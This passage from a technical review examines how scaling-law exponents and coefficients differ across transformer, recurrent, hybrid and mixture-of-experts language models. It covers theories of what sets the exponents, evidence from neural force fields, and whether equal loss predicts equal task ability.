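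The team repeated the sweeps with windows of 2,048 and 16,384 tokens. As the window grew, the best transformer became markedly smaller and trained on fewer tokens, while the best xLSTM hardly changed. xLSTM outperformed the transformer at all three lengths, by a wider margin at the longer ones. Losses can't be compared across window lengths, because longer windows let the team pack longer documents into a batch, which changes the data.

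A compute gain for a recurrent model should therefore be reported with the text length. The gain also depends on the baseline transformer. This study used full attention in every layer, but many current transformers restrict most layers to a limited window, which would leave less attention compute to save.

### Olmo Hybrid's fitted curves

Olmo Hybrid provides the most closely controlled comparison of a transformer, a pure recurrent model and a hybrid. Merrill and colleagues trained each design at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, on the same data and with the same optimizer settings. They measured loss as the average over 11 collections of held-out text. At each size they did one long run and obtained results at 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 tokens per parameter by lowering the learning rate to zero at each of those points. That gave 35 measurements per design, to which they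 fitted the Chinchilla formula:

| Design | Floor E | A | α | B | β | Frontier exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.65 | 108.8 | 0.252 | 83.5 | 0.213 | 0.115 |
| Hybrid | 1.60 | 71.1 | 0.226 | 81.7 | 0.219 | 0.111 |
| Pure Gated DeltaNet | 1.46 | 36.2 | 0.183 | 102.7 | 0.227 | 0.101 |

The last column follows from α and β. The transformer has the highest frontier exponent and the pure recurrent model the lowest. However, the floors differ in the opposite direction, and the fits cannot separate differences in exponent from differences in floor. The 95 percent interval for α is 0.14 to 0.34 for the transformer and 0.14 to 0.26 for pure Gated DeltaNet. The interval for the transformer's floor is 1.11 to 1.87 nats.

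These intervals may even be too narrow. The team calculated them by resampling the 35 measurements as if they were independent, but the five from each run share their early training.

Merrill and colleagues correctly call the exponents statistically indistinguishable, but this doesn't show that they are equal. If the true frontier exponents were 0.115 and 0.101, with a shared floor, pure Gated DeltaNet's compute gain would shrink about sevenfold over six orders of magnitude of compute.

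To compare the coefficients more precisely, Merrill and colleagues fixed both exponents at 0.22 for all three designs and fitted only E, A and B. The data coefficient was then 83.7 for the hybrid (interval 80.2 to 87.1) and 94.9 for the transformer (interval 88.7 to 102.0). They treat this as their most reliable result, and it matches their theory that a more expressive architecture improves the coefficients without changing the exponents.

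But the result depends on fixing the exponents. In the free fits, B is 81.7 for the hybrid and 83.5 for the transformer, and the hybrid's advantage appears in β and the floor instead. The hybrid's lower loss over the tested range is clearer from these runs than which part of the formula is responsible for it.

### Why the projected savings grow

Merrill and colleagues project how many tokens each design would need to reach a loss of 2.474 nats, the lowest in their experiments. A hybrid with 1 billion parameters would need 1.3 times fewer tokens than a transformer of the same size, and one with 70 billion would need 1.9 times fewer. If the two designs differed only in B, the saving would be the same at every size:

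(94.85/83.65)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.77

The growth must come from other differences. With shared exponents, the full expression for the saving at a target loss L* is

saving = [(B_T/B_H) · (L* − E_H − A_H/N^α) / (L* − E_T − A_T/N^α)]^(1/β)

where T stands for the transformer and H for the hybrid. The second fraction compares how much loss each design has left for its data penalty once the floor and the size penalty are taken out. In the appendix's version of the fixed-exponent fit, E is 1.55 for the transformer and 1.58 for the hybrid, and A is 66.63 and 65.09. Letting these differences in one at a time gives:

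| Differences included | Saving at 1B parameters | At 7B | At 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B only | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| B and A | 2.42 | 1.96 | 1.85 |
| B and E | 0.93 | 1.31 | 1.43 |
| B, A and E | 1.33 | 1.46 | 1.50 |
| Published projection, from the free fits | 1.32 | 1.68 | 1.89 |

The hybrid's lower A produces a saving that shrinks as models grow. The overall saving still grows, because the hybrid's floor is 0.03 nats higher and this disadvantage matters less at larger sizes. At 1 billion parameters, the transformer's size penalty leaves only 0.23 nats for its data penalty, so losing 0.03 of that cuts the saving substantially. At 70 billion, 0.65 nats remain, and losing 0.03 has much less effect. The saving never reaches 1.77.

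The published projection uses the free fits, where the mechanism is different. The hybrid's floor is 0.05 nats lower than the transformer's, but its size penalty is 0.07 nats larger at 1 billion parameters and 0.05 nats larger at 70 billion. To reach the same loss at 1 billion parameters, the hybrid therefore needs a smaller data penalty than the transformer, which cuts its saving by about a third. At 70 billion, the lower floor and the larger size penalty cancel.

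Most of the remaining saving at 70 billion comes from β. The difference between 0.219 and 0.213 multiplies the saving by about 1.9, while the difference in B multiplies it by only 1.1. (The product is slightly above the published 1.89 because the published coefficients are rounded.) So the largest projected saving depends mainly on a gap of 0.006 between two exponents that are indistinguishable according to the same study.

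The fixed target loss makes the projection harder to interpret. To reach 2.474 nats, the transformer would need 777 tokens per parameter at 1 billion parameters, 30 at 3 billion, 5 at 7 billion and 0.13 at 70 billion. Nobody would train a 70-billion-parameter model on 9 billion tokens, and the experiments covered only 10 to 160 tokens per parameter. Of the projected sizes, only 3 billion falls within that range. It is also the only size at which the 95 percent interval for the saving factor excludes 1, which would mean no saving. The estimate there is 1.57, with an interval of 1.11 to 2.50. At 70 billion, the interval is 0.71 to 5.81.

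Forecasters usually want to know how the gain changes with compute when each model has its best split of size and data. By the 6ND rule, the free fits give the hybrid a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.7 at both 10^18 and 10^22 FLOPs. With fixed exponents, the gain is also 1.7 at 10^18, but it falls to 1.6 at 10^20 and 1.35 at 10^22, and the hybrid's higher floor cancels it at roughly 2 × 10^24. Both fits describe the same runs almost perfectly.

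The projected losses are just as uncertain. At 10^22 FLOPs, Merrill and colleagues project a loss of 2.267 nats for the hybrid and 2.308 for the transformer, but the interval for the difference runs from 0.14 nats in the hybrid's favour to 0.06 in the transformer's. The interval excludes zero up to 10^20 FLOPs and includes it from 10^21, about where the experiments end. Pure Gated DeltaNet has such a low fitted loss floor that the free fits put it ahead of the hybrid at 10^23.

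None of these intervals accounts for error in the formula itself. Videau and colleagues held out 112 high-compute runs from another set of transformer experiments, and the additive formula's average error on them was 3.5 percent near the compute-optimal ratio. At a loss of 2.3 nats, that error is 0.08 nats, twice the projected gap. Two similar architectures would share some of this error, but nobody has measured how much.

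A full-scale training run gives more direct evidence. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo Hybrid reached the final Common Crawl loss of Olmo 3, a transformer of almost the same size, with 35 percent fewer tokens, a saving factor of about 1.5 at more than 10^23 FLOPs. The comparison covers only one pair of models and one source of text, and the two training runs differed in some minor settings. Still, the hybrid's advantage clearly persisted at a hundred times the compute of the small-scale experiments. The result fits a constant saving factor a little below 1.77 well and shows no sign yet of the projected growth.

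### How much attention to keep

The best share of recurrent layers may change with scale, so hybrids with different shares need separate scaling curves. Han and colleagues built models from repeated groups of M Lightning Attention layers followed by one ordinary attention layer, and fitted loss against training compute for several values of M. The hybrids had a lower loss than the pure-attention design throughout, and a large M, such as 7, did well at high compute budgets. The team used M = 7 for its 104-billion-parameter model and M = 4 for its 16-billion-parameter model.

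Merrill and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. At 60 to 190 million parameters, models with seven recurrent layers per attention layer did as well as or better than those with three. From 600 million to 1 billion parameters, three was usually better, so the larger models generally benefited from a higher proportion of attention layers.

The two teams disagree partly because they held different things equal. Merrill and colleagues compared models of the same nominal size, and they note that the seven-to-one design looks very favourable when they plot results against compute, since it has fewer attention layers to run. The Ring-linear curves already compare models by compute. They also come from sparse mixture-of-experts models with a simpler recurrent layer, so the best ratio might differ even if both teams had compared models the same way.

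The type of recurrent layer matters at least as much as the ratio. In the Olmo experiments, a hybrid with Mamba-2 layers beat the transformer at most sizes on a set of math, code and question-answering texts. At 1 billion parameters, however, it did worse, with 0.698 bits per byte against the transformer's 0.682. The hybrid with Gated DeltaNet layers scored 0.669 at that size. A developer who had tested the Mamba-2 hybrid only at smaller sizes would have expected it to beat the transformer at 1 billion parameters too.

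Details within a layer can also shift the loss considerably. Han and colleagues lowered their training loss by about 0.04 nats by changing only how the decay rate varies across the heads of each Lightning layer, which is as large as the gap Merrill and colleagues project between hybrid and transformer models at 10^22 FLOPs.

### Separate curves for short and long texts

An average over all tokens can hide differences in how well models use distant text. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore fits separate scaling laws for short and long texts. It compares a full-attention transformer with six hybrids that alternate full attention with a more efficient kind of layer. In three hybrids, the efficient layers attend only to the last 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens. The other three use Lightning Attention, Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet.

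The main experiments covered four model sizes from 15 to 104 million non-embedding parameters, with context windows of 16,000 tokens and 100 to 1,000 training tokens per parameter. For short texts, the team measured ordinary loss on web documents averaging about 500 tokens. For long texts, it used LongPPL, which scores only the tokens that distant text helps to predict. A token counts if a reference model, Llama-3.1-8B, predicts it more than 2 nats better with the full document than with nearby text alone, and reasonably well overall.

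In government reports of about 13,300 tokens, an average of 78 tokens per document (0.6 percent) met this test. A model whose loss was one nat higher on each of these tokens would have an average loss on the document just 0.006 nats higher, too little to detect in an ordinary scaling study.

The ordinary loss curves of all seven designs almost coincided. On long texts, the designs differed widely after short training, and the hybrid with the 2,048-token window was clearly the worst. With more training, the gaps shrank until all the hybrids were close to the full-attention model. Even the short training used 100 tokens per parameter, five times the usual compute-optimal ratio, so a standard Chinchilla-style sweep would stop before the gaps shrank.

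The convergence suggests that the layers without full attention affect how quickly a hybrid learns to use distant text more than how well it eventually does so. The fit alone can't confirm this, because the formula has no floor and every curve therefore heads towards zero. But another experiment supports it. When Qiao and colleagues limited the full-attention layers of trained hybrids to about 2,000 tokens, performance on long texts dropped sharply, while limiting the recurrent layers in the same way made little difference. These hybrids relied almost entirely on full attention to use distant text, and they all had the same amount of full attention.

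The overlap in ordinary loss seems to conflict with Olmo Hybrid's advantage. This may be because Qiao and colleagues gave their Gated DeltaNet layers narrower values to match the transformer's parameter count, and for the same reason left out the short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens before the recurrent update. Olmo Hybrid keeps the wider values and the convolution, so part of its advantage may come from them rather than from the recurrence.

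Qiao and colleagues tested the convolution separately in their smallest model. It lowered the ordinary loss at every training length, by 0.013 to 0.032 nats. On long texts, it improved LongPPL from 91.4 to 80.8 at 100 tokens per parameter, but worsened it from 11.0 to 11.4 at 1,000 tokens per parameter.

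## What might fix an exponent, and what might move it

The experiments on mixture-of-experts and hybrid models are compatible with equal exponents, but also with differences that would matter at full scale. An explanation of why loss follows a power law would help, because it would imply which design changes can alter the exponent. Some proposed explanations trace the exponent to the training data, and one traces it to how networks represent and learn things, regardless of the data. Both kinds of explanation leave architecture little influence over the exponent, yet in experiments on molecules, changing the architecture changed the exponent almost threefold.

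### The dimension of the data

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) attributes the exponent to the geometry of the data. An image consists of thousands of numbers, but real images vary in far fewer independent ways, so they lie near a surface of lower dimension d, called the data manifold. When D training examples cover this surface, the typical distance from a new input to the nearest example is proportional to D^(−1/d). Halving that distance takes 2^d times as many examples.

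A network that fits its training examples exactly makes its errors in the gaps between them. If it fills those gaps with roughly straight lines, its error grows as the square of the distance, and a squared-error loss grows as the fourth power. The loss then falls as

L ∝ D^(−4/d)

The same argument applies to model size, with N regions in place of D examples, so the size and data exponents should be equal.

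In artificial tasks with a known dimension, the measured data exponents followed this rule. For image classifiers on standard datasets, the relationship was less clear. Switching datasets or adding noise to the images changed the exponent substantially, but merging categories into broader ones did not. For language, the rule would convert Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents of 0.34 and 0.28 into a dimension of 12 to 14, but that only restates the exponents unless someone measures the dimension independently.

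A new architecture might still change the exponent, 4/d, in two ways. The 4 reflects how accurately the network interpolates between training points, so a design that follows curves more closely could raise it. The d is the dimension of the data as the trained network represents them, which may differ between designs.

### Power-law spectra

A related argument divides the data into independent patterns and ranks them by how much of the variation each one explains. This ranking is the spectrum of the data. Suppose pattern i explains a share proportional to i^−(1+s). A model that has learned the n strongest patterns still misses

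Σ_{i>n} i^−(1+s) ≈ n^−s / s

so its loss falls as n^−s. Bahri and colleagues show that in linear models, where n grows in proportion to the limiting resource, both the size exponent and the data exponent equal s.

Millidge (2025), in *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves*, extends this picture to deep networks but warns that this is "not completely rigorous". Networks learn the strongest patterns first, and a model ten times larger learns about ten times as many. The dataset therefore determines the general shape of the curve, while architecture and dataset together set its coefficients. Millidge allows that designs such as LSTMs may scale worse, and that a network too limited to capture core properties of the data may not follow a power law.

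A follow-up essay, *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026), adds that a power-law spectrum is not enough for steady scaling. A dataset of coin flips with many different biases can have such a spectrum, but a model soon learns the biases and then has nothing left to learn. Steady scaling also requires useful information at every level of detail, with rarer distinctions individually less useful but more numerous, and an architecture, training method and objective that do not limit learning.

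That condition makes the account hard to refute, because either result fits it. A steeper curve for a new design would mean that the transformer had been holding learning back, and parallel curves would mean that neither design had. Researchers can use the account to predict a new architecture's exponent only if they can tell independently whether the transformer is still a bottleneck. Also, in the linear models where the mathematics is exact, the spectrum is a property of the features that a model computes from the data, so two architectures that compute different features could have different spectra.

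### Skills learned in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, replace continuous patterns with discrete skills, which they call quanta. Completing a sum and continuing a numbered list are examples. A model either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used skills first. The chance that a token calls on skill k is

p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ

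where ζ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Learning a skill lowers the loss on the tokens that use it from L₀ to L₀ − Δ. After n skills, the average loss is

L = L₀ − Δ + Δ·Σ_{k>n} p_k ≈ L₀ − Δ + (Δ/αζ)·n^−α

The floor is L₀ − Δ, and the loss above it falls as n^−α, where n is the number of skills the model has learned. If every skill takes c parameters, a model with N parameters can hold N/c skills, so the loss above the floor falls as N^−α and the size exponent is α.

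Data works differently, because rare skills take longer to appear. If a model needs T examples of a skill to learn it, the last skill it learns satisfies D·p_n = T. This gives

n ∝ (D/T)^(1/(α+1)) and L − (L₀ − Δ) ∝ D^(−α/(α+1))

The data exponent β should therefore equal α/(α+1), which is always smaller than α. A size exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, close to Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.28. The later refit of the same runs put the data exponent at about 0.37, which is inconsistent with the model. One likely cause of such mismatches, which Michaud and colleagues acknowledge, is that larger networks learn more from each example in practice, while in their model size and data limit the number of skills separately.

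An experiment confirmed the mechanism on an artificial task made of 500 separate puzzles, whose frequencies followed a power law. Small networks learned each puzzle abruptly, but the average loss fell smoothly at about the predicted rates.

The evidence from language is much weaker. In Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text, the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at one model size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues also grouped 10,000 tokens by which parameters the smallest Pythia model seemed to use for them. The size of the groups fell with rank as k^−1.24, whereas the family's measured size exponent of 0.083 would imply k^−1.08. They put the uncertainty in the 1.24 at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with any α from about 0.04 to 0.44, which covers nearly every published value.

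In this model, a new architecture can change c and T, the numbers of parameters and examples needed to learn a skill. These changes affect only the coefficients, not the exponent, because c and T are the same for every skill. Suppose instead that skill k needs parameters in proportion to k^s. A model of size N then learns about N^(1/(1+s)) skills, and the size exponent drops to α/(1+s). An architecture that reduces the parameters needed for rare skills relative to common ones would therefore have a steeper curve.

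### Exponents from generic mechanisms

Liu and Gore derive a separate penalty from each of three features of current language models. Their argument does not require a power law in the data.

A language model ends with a softmax, a function that turns raw scores into probabilities. As the model becomes more confident, changes in the scores alter the probabilities less, so the error signals that drive learning weaken. The loss then falls as τ^(−1/3), where τ is the sum of the learning rates over all training steps. If the batch size and peak learning rate are constant and the model sees the data only once, τ is proportional to the number of tokens D.

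The other two penalties come from the network's shape. A network of width m represents many more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap, and their interference adds a loss proportional to 1/m. Its ℓ layers mostly make similar small corrections, whose errors partly average out, leaving a loss proportional to 1/ℓ. Altogether,

L = E + c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about 12m²ℓ parameters. For a fixed total N, the last two terms are smallest when m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ). Width and depth then both grow as N^(1/3), so the size penalty shrinks as N^(−1/3). With α and β both at 1/3, the frontier exponent αβ/(α+β) is 1/6.

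Liu and Gore tested the formula on Pythia, on the reconstructed Chinchilla runs and on Farseer, another family of transformers. In their main fits they fixed the exponents at the predicted values and adjusted only the coefficients and the floor. The good match shows that the theory is compatible with the data, but other exponents might fit as well. Their appendices contain a harder test, with the exponents free:

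| Penalty | Predicted exponent | Pythia | Chinchilla | Farseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time or data | 0.33 | 0.31 to 0.37 | 0.34 ± 0.01 | 0.35 ± 0.01 |
| Width | 1 | not reported | 0.87 ± 0.06 | not separable |
| Depth | 1 | not reported | 0.97 ± 0.20 | not separable |
| Model size | 0.33 | not reported | 0.30, from width and depth | 0.30 ± 0.01 |

The data exponent agrees well with the prediction. The size exponent is about 0.30 in both families, a little lower than predicted, but this would reduce the frontier exponent only from 0.167 to 0.16. Liu and Gore left out the least-trained Chinchilla runs and the 80 Farseer runs with the highest loss because they expect the formula to hold only for large, well-trained models.

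Several other studies of dense transformers found frontier exponents of about 0.09 to 0.12. Liu and Gore suggest that exponents may depend on the data early in training, when predictions are still vague, and settle at 1/3 only later. If so, small experiments on a new architecture could measure the early exponent and understate how fast its loss will fall at full scale. Michaud and colleagues' much lower size exponent for Pythia, 0.083, comes from a fit without a floor.

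D'Amico, Bocchi and Negri (2026) support part of this account in *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves*. They trained a single-layer network on random inputs, which contain no power-law structure, and its error still followed power laws as its weights grew. This happened with logistic loss, the two-category counterpart of softmax training, but not with squared error. Similar laws appeared in three kinds of image classifier. But the exponents depended on the training algorithm and other details, so networks that share this mechanism can still have different exponents.

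Liu and Gore expect mixture-of-experts models to share the exponents, but they tested only three families of dense transformers. Whether recurrent models share them is also untested. These models usually keep the softmax and a limited width, but their fixed-size state could add a penalty that the formula lacks.

A new design seems most likely to depart from the theory in its depth penalty. Liu and Gore found in earlier work on a simplified network that the penalty falls as 1/ℓ³ if successive layers trace out a smooth computation instead of averaging their errors. Using that result in the derivation raises the size exponent from 1/3 to 3/7, but the frontier exponent only from 1/6 to 3/16, because data still limits progress. The compute-equivalent gain would then grow as C^(1/9), about doubling with every thousandfold increase in compute.

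The formula also suggests another explanation for the LSTM's shallow curve. Gundlach and colleagues widened their LSTMs but kept them at one layer, so any depth penalty would stay constant and raise the loss floor. An increase of about 0.9 nats would account for the whole gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents. However, their two-layer LSTMs did worse, which counts against this explanation unless those models were poorly tuned.

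### Expressivity and the coefficients

Merrill and colleagues extend the quantization model to explain why hybrids reach a lower loss. Architectures differ in which computations they can carry out exactly, a property called expressivity. For example, a transformer has a fixed number of layers and struggles to track a long series of updates to a variable, while some recurrent layers can do this.

In the extended model, an architecture cannot express a fraction ε of the skills. It may still approximate them, perhaps by memorising common cases. An inexpressible skill takes c′ parameters instead of c and T′ examples instead of T, and lowers the loss by Δ′ instead of Δ. It costs at least as much as an expressible skill and helps no more. The paper's Theorem 4 then gives

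L(N) − L∞ ∝ A·N^−α, with A = (L₀ − L∞)·(c + ε(c′ − c))^α

L(D) − L∞ ∝ B·D^(−α/(α+1)), with B = (1 − ε)·Δ·T^(α/(α+1)) + ε·Δ′·T′^(α/(α+1))

L∞ = L₀ − (1 − ε)·Δ − ε·Δ′

The fraction ε affects both coefficients and can affect the floor L∞, but it does not appear in either exponent. A more expressive architecture has a smaller ε and a lower loss at every size and amount of data. The floor falls only if Δ′ is smaller than Δ, that is, if the less expressive design never fully learns the skills it cannot express. If it does fully learn them but needs more resources to do so, both designs approach the same floor, and the absolute gap between their losses closes.

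The exponent stays the same because of the assumption that a skill's chance of being inexpressible does not depend on how common the skill is. If rare skills were more likely to be inexpressible, a less expressive architecture would fall behind as it reached them, and its curve would look shallower over that range. Nobody has a list of the skills in real text that could be used to check the assumption.

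Merrill and colleagues think their measurements fit best if inexpressible skills need more examples but no more parameters, and are eventually learned in full. The hybrid's lower data coefficient is compatible with many values of ε. If the hybrid could express every skill, its advantage would follow if the transformer needed 48 times as many examples for 10 percent of skills, or about 5 times as many for 30 percent. The theory also requires α and β to differ, since a data exponent of 0.22 implies a size exponent of 0.28, but the fit that produced the hybrid's coefficient fixed both at 0.22.

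A test of one component counts against the explanation. Olmo Hybrid's recurrent layers can flip the sign of a stored value when they update it, as well as fade or erase it. When the team removed this ability, small hybrids became much worse at tracking variables. With 128 updates, accuracy fell from near perfect to 36 percent. In language models with 1 billion parameters, the same change made almost no difference:

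| Hybrid at 1 billion parameters | Math | Code | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| With sign flips | 0.604 | 0.488 | 0.914 |
| Without sign flips | 0.605 | 0.484 | 0.912 |

The scores are in bits per byte, and lower is better. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge the possible conflict with their theory. They suggest that the recurrent layers may help for some other reason, or may be more expressive than attention even without sign flips. Their less expressive Mamba-2 hybrid did worse, which fits the theory, but Mamba-2 also differs from Gated DeltaNet in other ways.

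### Built-in symmetry

The clearest evidence that architecture can change an exponent comes from chemistry. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2026) trained networks to predict a molecule's energy and the force on each of its atoms. Rotating a molecule rotates the forces but leaves the energy unchanged. An equivariant network follows this rule by construction, while an unconstrained one has to learn it from examples.

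They compared four designs that all pass information between nearby atoms. The unconstrained network uses raw relative positions. EGNN carries vectors that rotate with the molecule. GemNet-OC uses distances and angles, including angles involving four atoms, and eSEN carries more detailed geometric quantities. Each model made one pass through up to 34 million molecules (about 920 million atoms).

| Design | Parameters | Size exponent | Data exponent | Compute exponent | Exponent in GPU-hours |
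|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 2 to 79 million | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.142 | 0.21 |
| EGNN | 0.8 to 63 million | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.173 | 0.27 |
| GemNet-OC | 0.3 to 8 million | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.255 | 0.33 |
| eSEN | 0.4 to 4 million | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.403 | 0.45 |

With these fits, eSEN's compute-equivalent gain over the unconstrained network grows as C^0.65, from about 2 when the unconstrained network uses 10^15 FLOPs to about 40 when it uses 10^17. The transformer's gain over the LSTM grew less than half as fast on a logarithmic scale. Counting FLOPs does not account for how slowly the equivariant designs run, but the exponents have the same order when compute is measured in GPU-hours, although they are closer together.

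Differences in floor are unlikely to explain a gap this large, since the fitted floors were close to zero for every design. Tuning is a bigger concern, because Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tuned three of the designs at about 1 million parameters and took eSEN's settings from earlier work. They also kept depth fixed as they widened the networks, and eSEN's models span only a tenfold range of sizes.

The designs also differ in more than symmetry. GemNet-OC scales better than EGNN even though its internal features are simpler under rotation, perhaps because it considers four atoms at a time. Within eSEN, where the comparison is cleaner, including more detailed geometric features raised the compute exponent from 0.35 to 0.40.

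Training an unconstrained network to respect the symmetry did not have the same effect. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh added a penalty for wrong predictions on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. The data exponent rose from 0.31 to 0.40, but the size exponent fell from 0.28 to 0.25, and the compute exponent hardly changed. The extra copies also made each step take six times as much compute.

The data-manifold argument cannot easily explain these results. A molecule with 20 atoms has 60 coordinates, and rotation accounts for only 3 of them. Removing those 3 would raise an exponent proportional to 1/d by about 5 percent, while the measured data exponent more than doubled. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that symmetry does more than reduce the dimension of the data, and that a theory of the effect is still missing.

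It is unclear whether anything similar could happen in language. Rotation changes the right answer for a molecule in an exactly known way, and most of language has no comparable rule for a designer to build in. The force networks also predict numbers instead of probabilities and have no softmax output, so their varied exponents do not contradict Liu and Gore's theory of language models. Tracking variables may be the nearest counterpart in text, since some recurrent layers can do it exactly and transformers cannot, but the sign-flip test found little benefit for ordinary language modelling. The chemistry result still refutes the general claim that a flexible network, given enough data and compute, can always match the exponent of a design with the right structure built in.

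### Which design changes would break an old forecast

A forecast that reuses the transformer's exponents fails under different conditions in each account:

| Explanation of the exponent | Changes that would alter it |
|---|---|
| Data manifold | Different data, or a network that interpolates more accurately or represents the data in fewer dimensions |
| Power-law spectrum | Different data or a narrower objective, or a design that removes a bottleneck in the transformer |
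| Skills in order of frequency | Different data, or a design that changes the cost of rare skills relative to common ones |
| Generic mechanisms | Replacing the softmax, preventing features from interfering, or making layers build on one another |
| Expressivity | New abilities that help mainly with rare skills, contrary to the theory's assumption |
| Built-in structure | Adding or removing an exact rule of the task |

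Two experiments on a single architecture could help decide between these accounts. Training on text with a different distribution of skills should change the exponent if the data fix it, but only the coefficients if Liu and Gore are right. Replacing the softmax and training on the same text should change the exponent only if Liu and Gore are right. Both experiments would need well-trained models, because Liu and Gore expect the data to influence the exponent early in training.

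## Whether equal loss means equal ability across architectures

Even a perfect scaling law for a new architecture would predict only its loss. Most people who want a forecast care about what the model will be able to do, such as pass an exam or write working software. Forecasters therefore predict loss from compute, and then task performance from loss. Experiments with Llama and Mamba suggest that a single curve relating loss to task performance can fit both architectures. But some mixture-of-experts, recurrent and hybrid models do better or worse on particular tasks than expected from their loss, and training after pretraining can add a great deal of ability without changing the pretraining loss.

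### From loss to task scores

For a multiple-choice test, a common assumption is that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as the loss L falls:

accuracy = c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here c is the score from guessing, L₀ is the loss at which a model's score is halfway between c and a perfect score, and k sets how abruptly the score rises.

The curve can magnify small errors from the first step. Suppose k is 10 and there are four possible answers, so c is 0.25. An error of 0.04 nats is about the gap that Merrill and colleagues project between their hybrid and their transformer at 10^22 FLOPs. It changes the predicted accuracy by 7.5 points if the model's loss is at the midpoint, but by only 1.4 points if the loss is 0.3 nats below the midpoint.

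Performance on real tasks often does not follow a simple curve as pretraining loss changes. Some earlier work had found that the relationship becomes a straight line after a suitable transformation. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data and found a close fit to such a line in only 39 percent of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

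Accuracy is erratic partly because it depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one. If a model raises the probability of the right answer from 20 to 30 percent, its loss on that answer falls by 0.41 nats, but it still gets the question wrong if it assigns 35 percent to another answer. Many researchers therefore predict the loss on the right answer instead of the accuracy. The loss follows a smoother curve, but anyone who needs the accuracy must then estimate it from the loss.

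### Llama and Mamba on the same curve

The main evidence that the second step survives a change of architecture comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. They compared the loss of each model on ordinary text with its loss on the correct answers to nine sets of questions, which cover common sense, science and academic subjects. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and fitted the formula

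L_task = E_task + J·(L_text − E_text)^κ

E_task and E_text are the two floors, and J and κ are fitted constants. The formula follows from two ordinary scaling laws. If the reducible loss falls as a·C^−p on text and as b·C^−q on the task, eliminating C gives

κ = q/p and J = b·a^(−q/p)

If two architectures share this curve, a design that raises the exponent on text by 10 percent must also raise the exponent on the task by 10 percent. Equal loss on text also means equal loss on the task, so a compute-equivalent gain measured on text applies unchanged to the task. A forecaster would need a new first step for each architecture but could keep the second.

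To test this, Mayilvahanan and colleagues changed one part of the training setup at a time. They trained Llama and Mamba models of about 420 million parameters on three collections of text, with two tokenizers. They also varied model size, context length and optimizer settings, and compared published GPT, Llama and Mamba models. Llama and GPT are dense transformers, while Mamba is linear-recurrent.

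Changing the training data moved the curve substantially. Changing the architecture or the tokenizer moved it only slightly, and the other changes made almost no difference. The effect of data is visible in single checkpoints, each after about 8 billion tokens of training:

| Training data | Design | Average loss on text | Average loss on tasks | Loss on ARC-Easy | Loss on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
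| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 5.27 | 2.14 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 5.73 | 2.24 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 6.07 | 4.51 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 5.96 | 4.46 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 6.34 | 5.04 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 6.25 | 5.33 |

FineWeb-Edu is web text selected for educational value, and the version of the Pile leaves out copyrighted works. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The task average covers five of the nine sets.

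The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same average text loss, 3.58, but their average task losses differ by 0.74. Swapping Llama for Mamba on the same data changes the average task loss by at most 0.16.

The large effect of data matters most to a developer choosing what to train on. Someone forecasting a new architecture can hold the data fixed, and then the smaller differences between designs matter. On FineWeb-Edu, Mamba's task loss was 0.16 lower than Llama's, even though its loss on text was slightly higher. That gap is about half as large as the drop in Llama's task loss when it grew from 365 to 417 million parameters. For a pair of smaller models, the gap was 0.18. With the other two datasets, the gaps were smaller and changed sign between model sizes, so they may be noise.

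Mayilvahanan and colleagues go further than their evidence when they argue that other architectures are unlikely to change the curve much because Llama, GPT and Mamba cover the dominant designs. By the 6ND rule, their own 420-million-parameter runs used about 2 × 10^19 FLOPs, and the study includes no mixture-of-experts or hybrid models. Their context windows went up to only about 3,000 tokens, and none of the nine question sets requires a model to find something in a long document. They also mention earlier work in which gradually adding layers during training changed how loss translated into accuracy.

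The results are also about loss, which can follow a smooth curve even when a model has no useful ability. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, Mamba's loss followed the fitted curve well while its accuracy never rose above the level of guessing.

### Experts, knowledge and reasoning

Mixture-of-experts models are the best-documented case in which loss alone is misleading. Jelassi and colleagues (2024) found in *Mixture of Parrots* that adding experts improves memorisation more than reasoning. A likely reason is that an expert can store facts relevant to few tokens, but an idle expert doesn't help the model work through a problem.

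Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained models of varying sparsity and found that, among those with identical training loss, models that used more compute per token had higher reasoning accuracy. Performance also depended on the ratio of training tokens to total parameters, including inactive ones. Memorisation improved as parameters were added, while reasoning was best at an intermediate ratio and needed a lot of data.

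On this evidence, mixture-of-experts models need a different loss-to-reasoning curve for each level of active compute. A curve fitted to dense models would overestimate the reasoning score of a very sparse model with the same loss.

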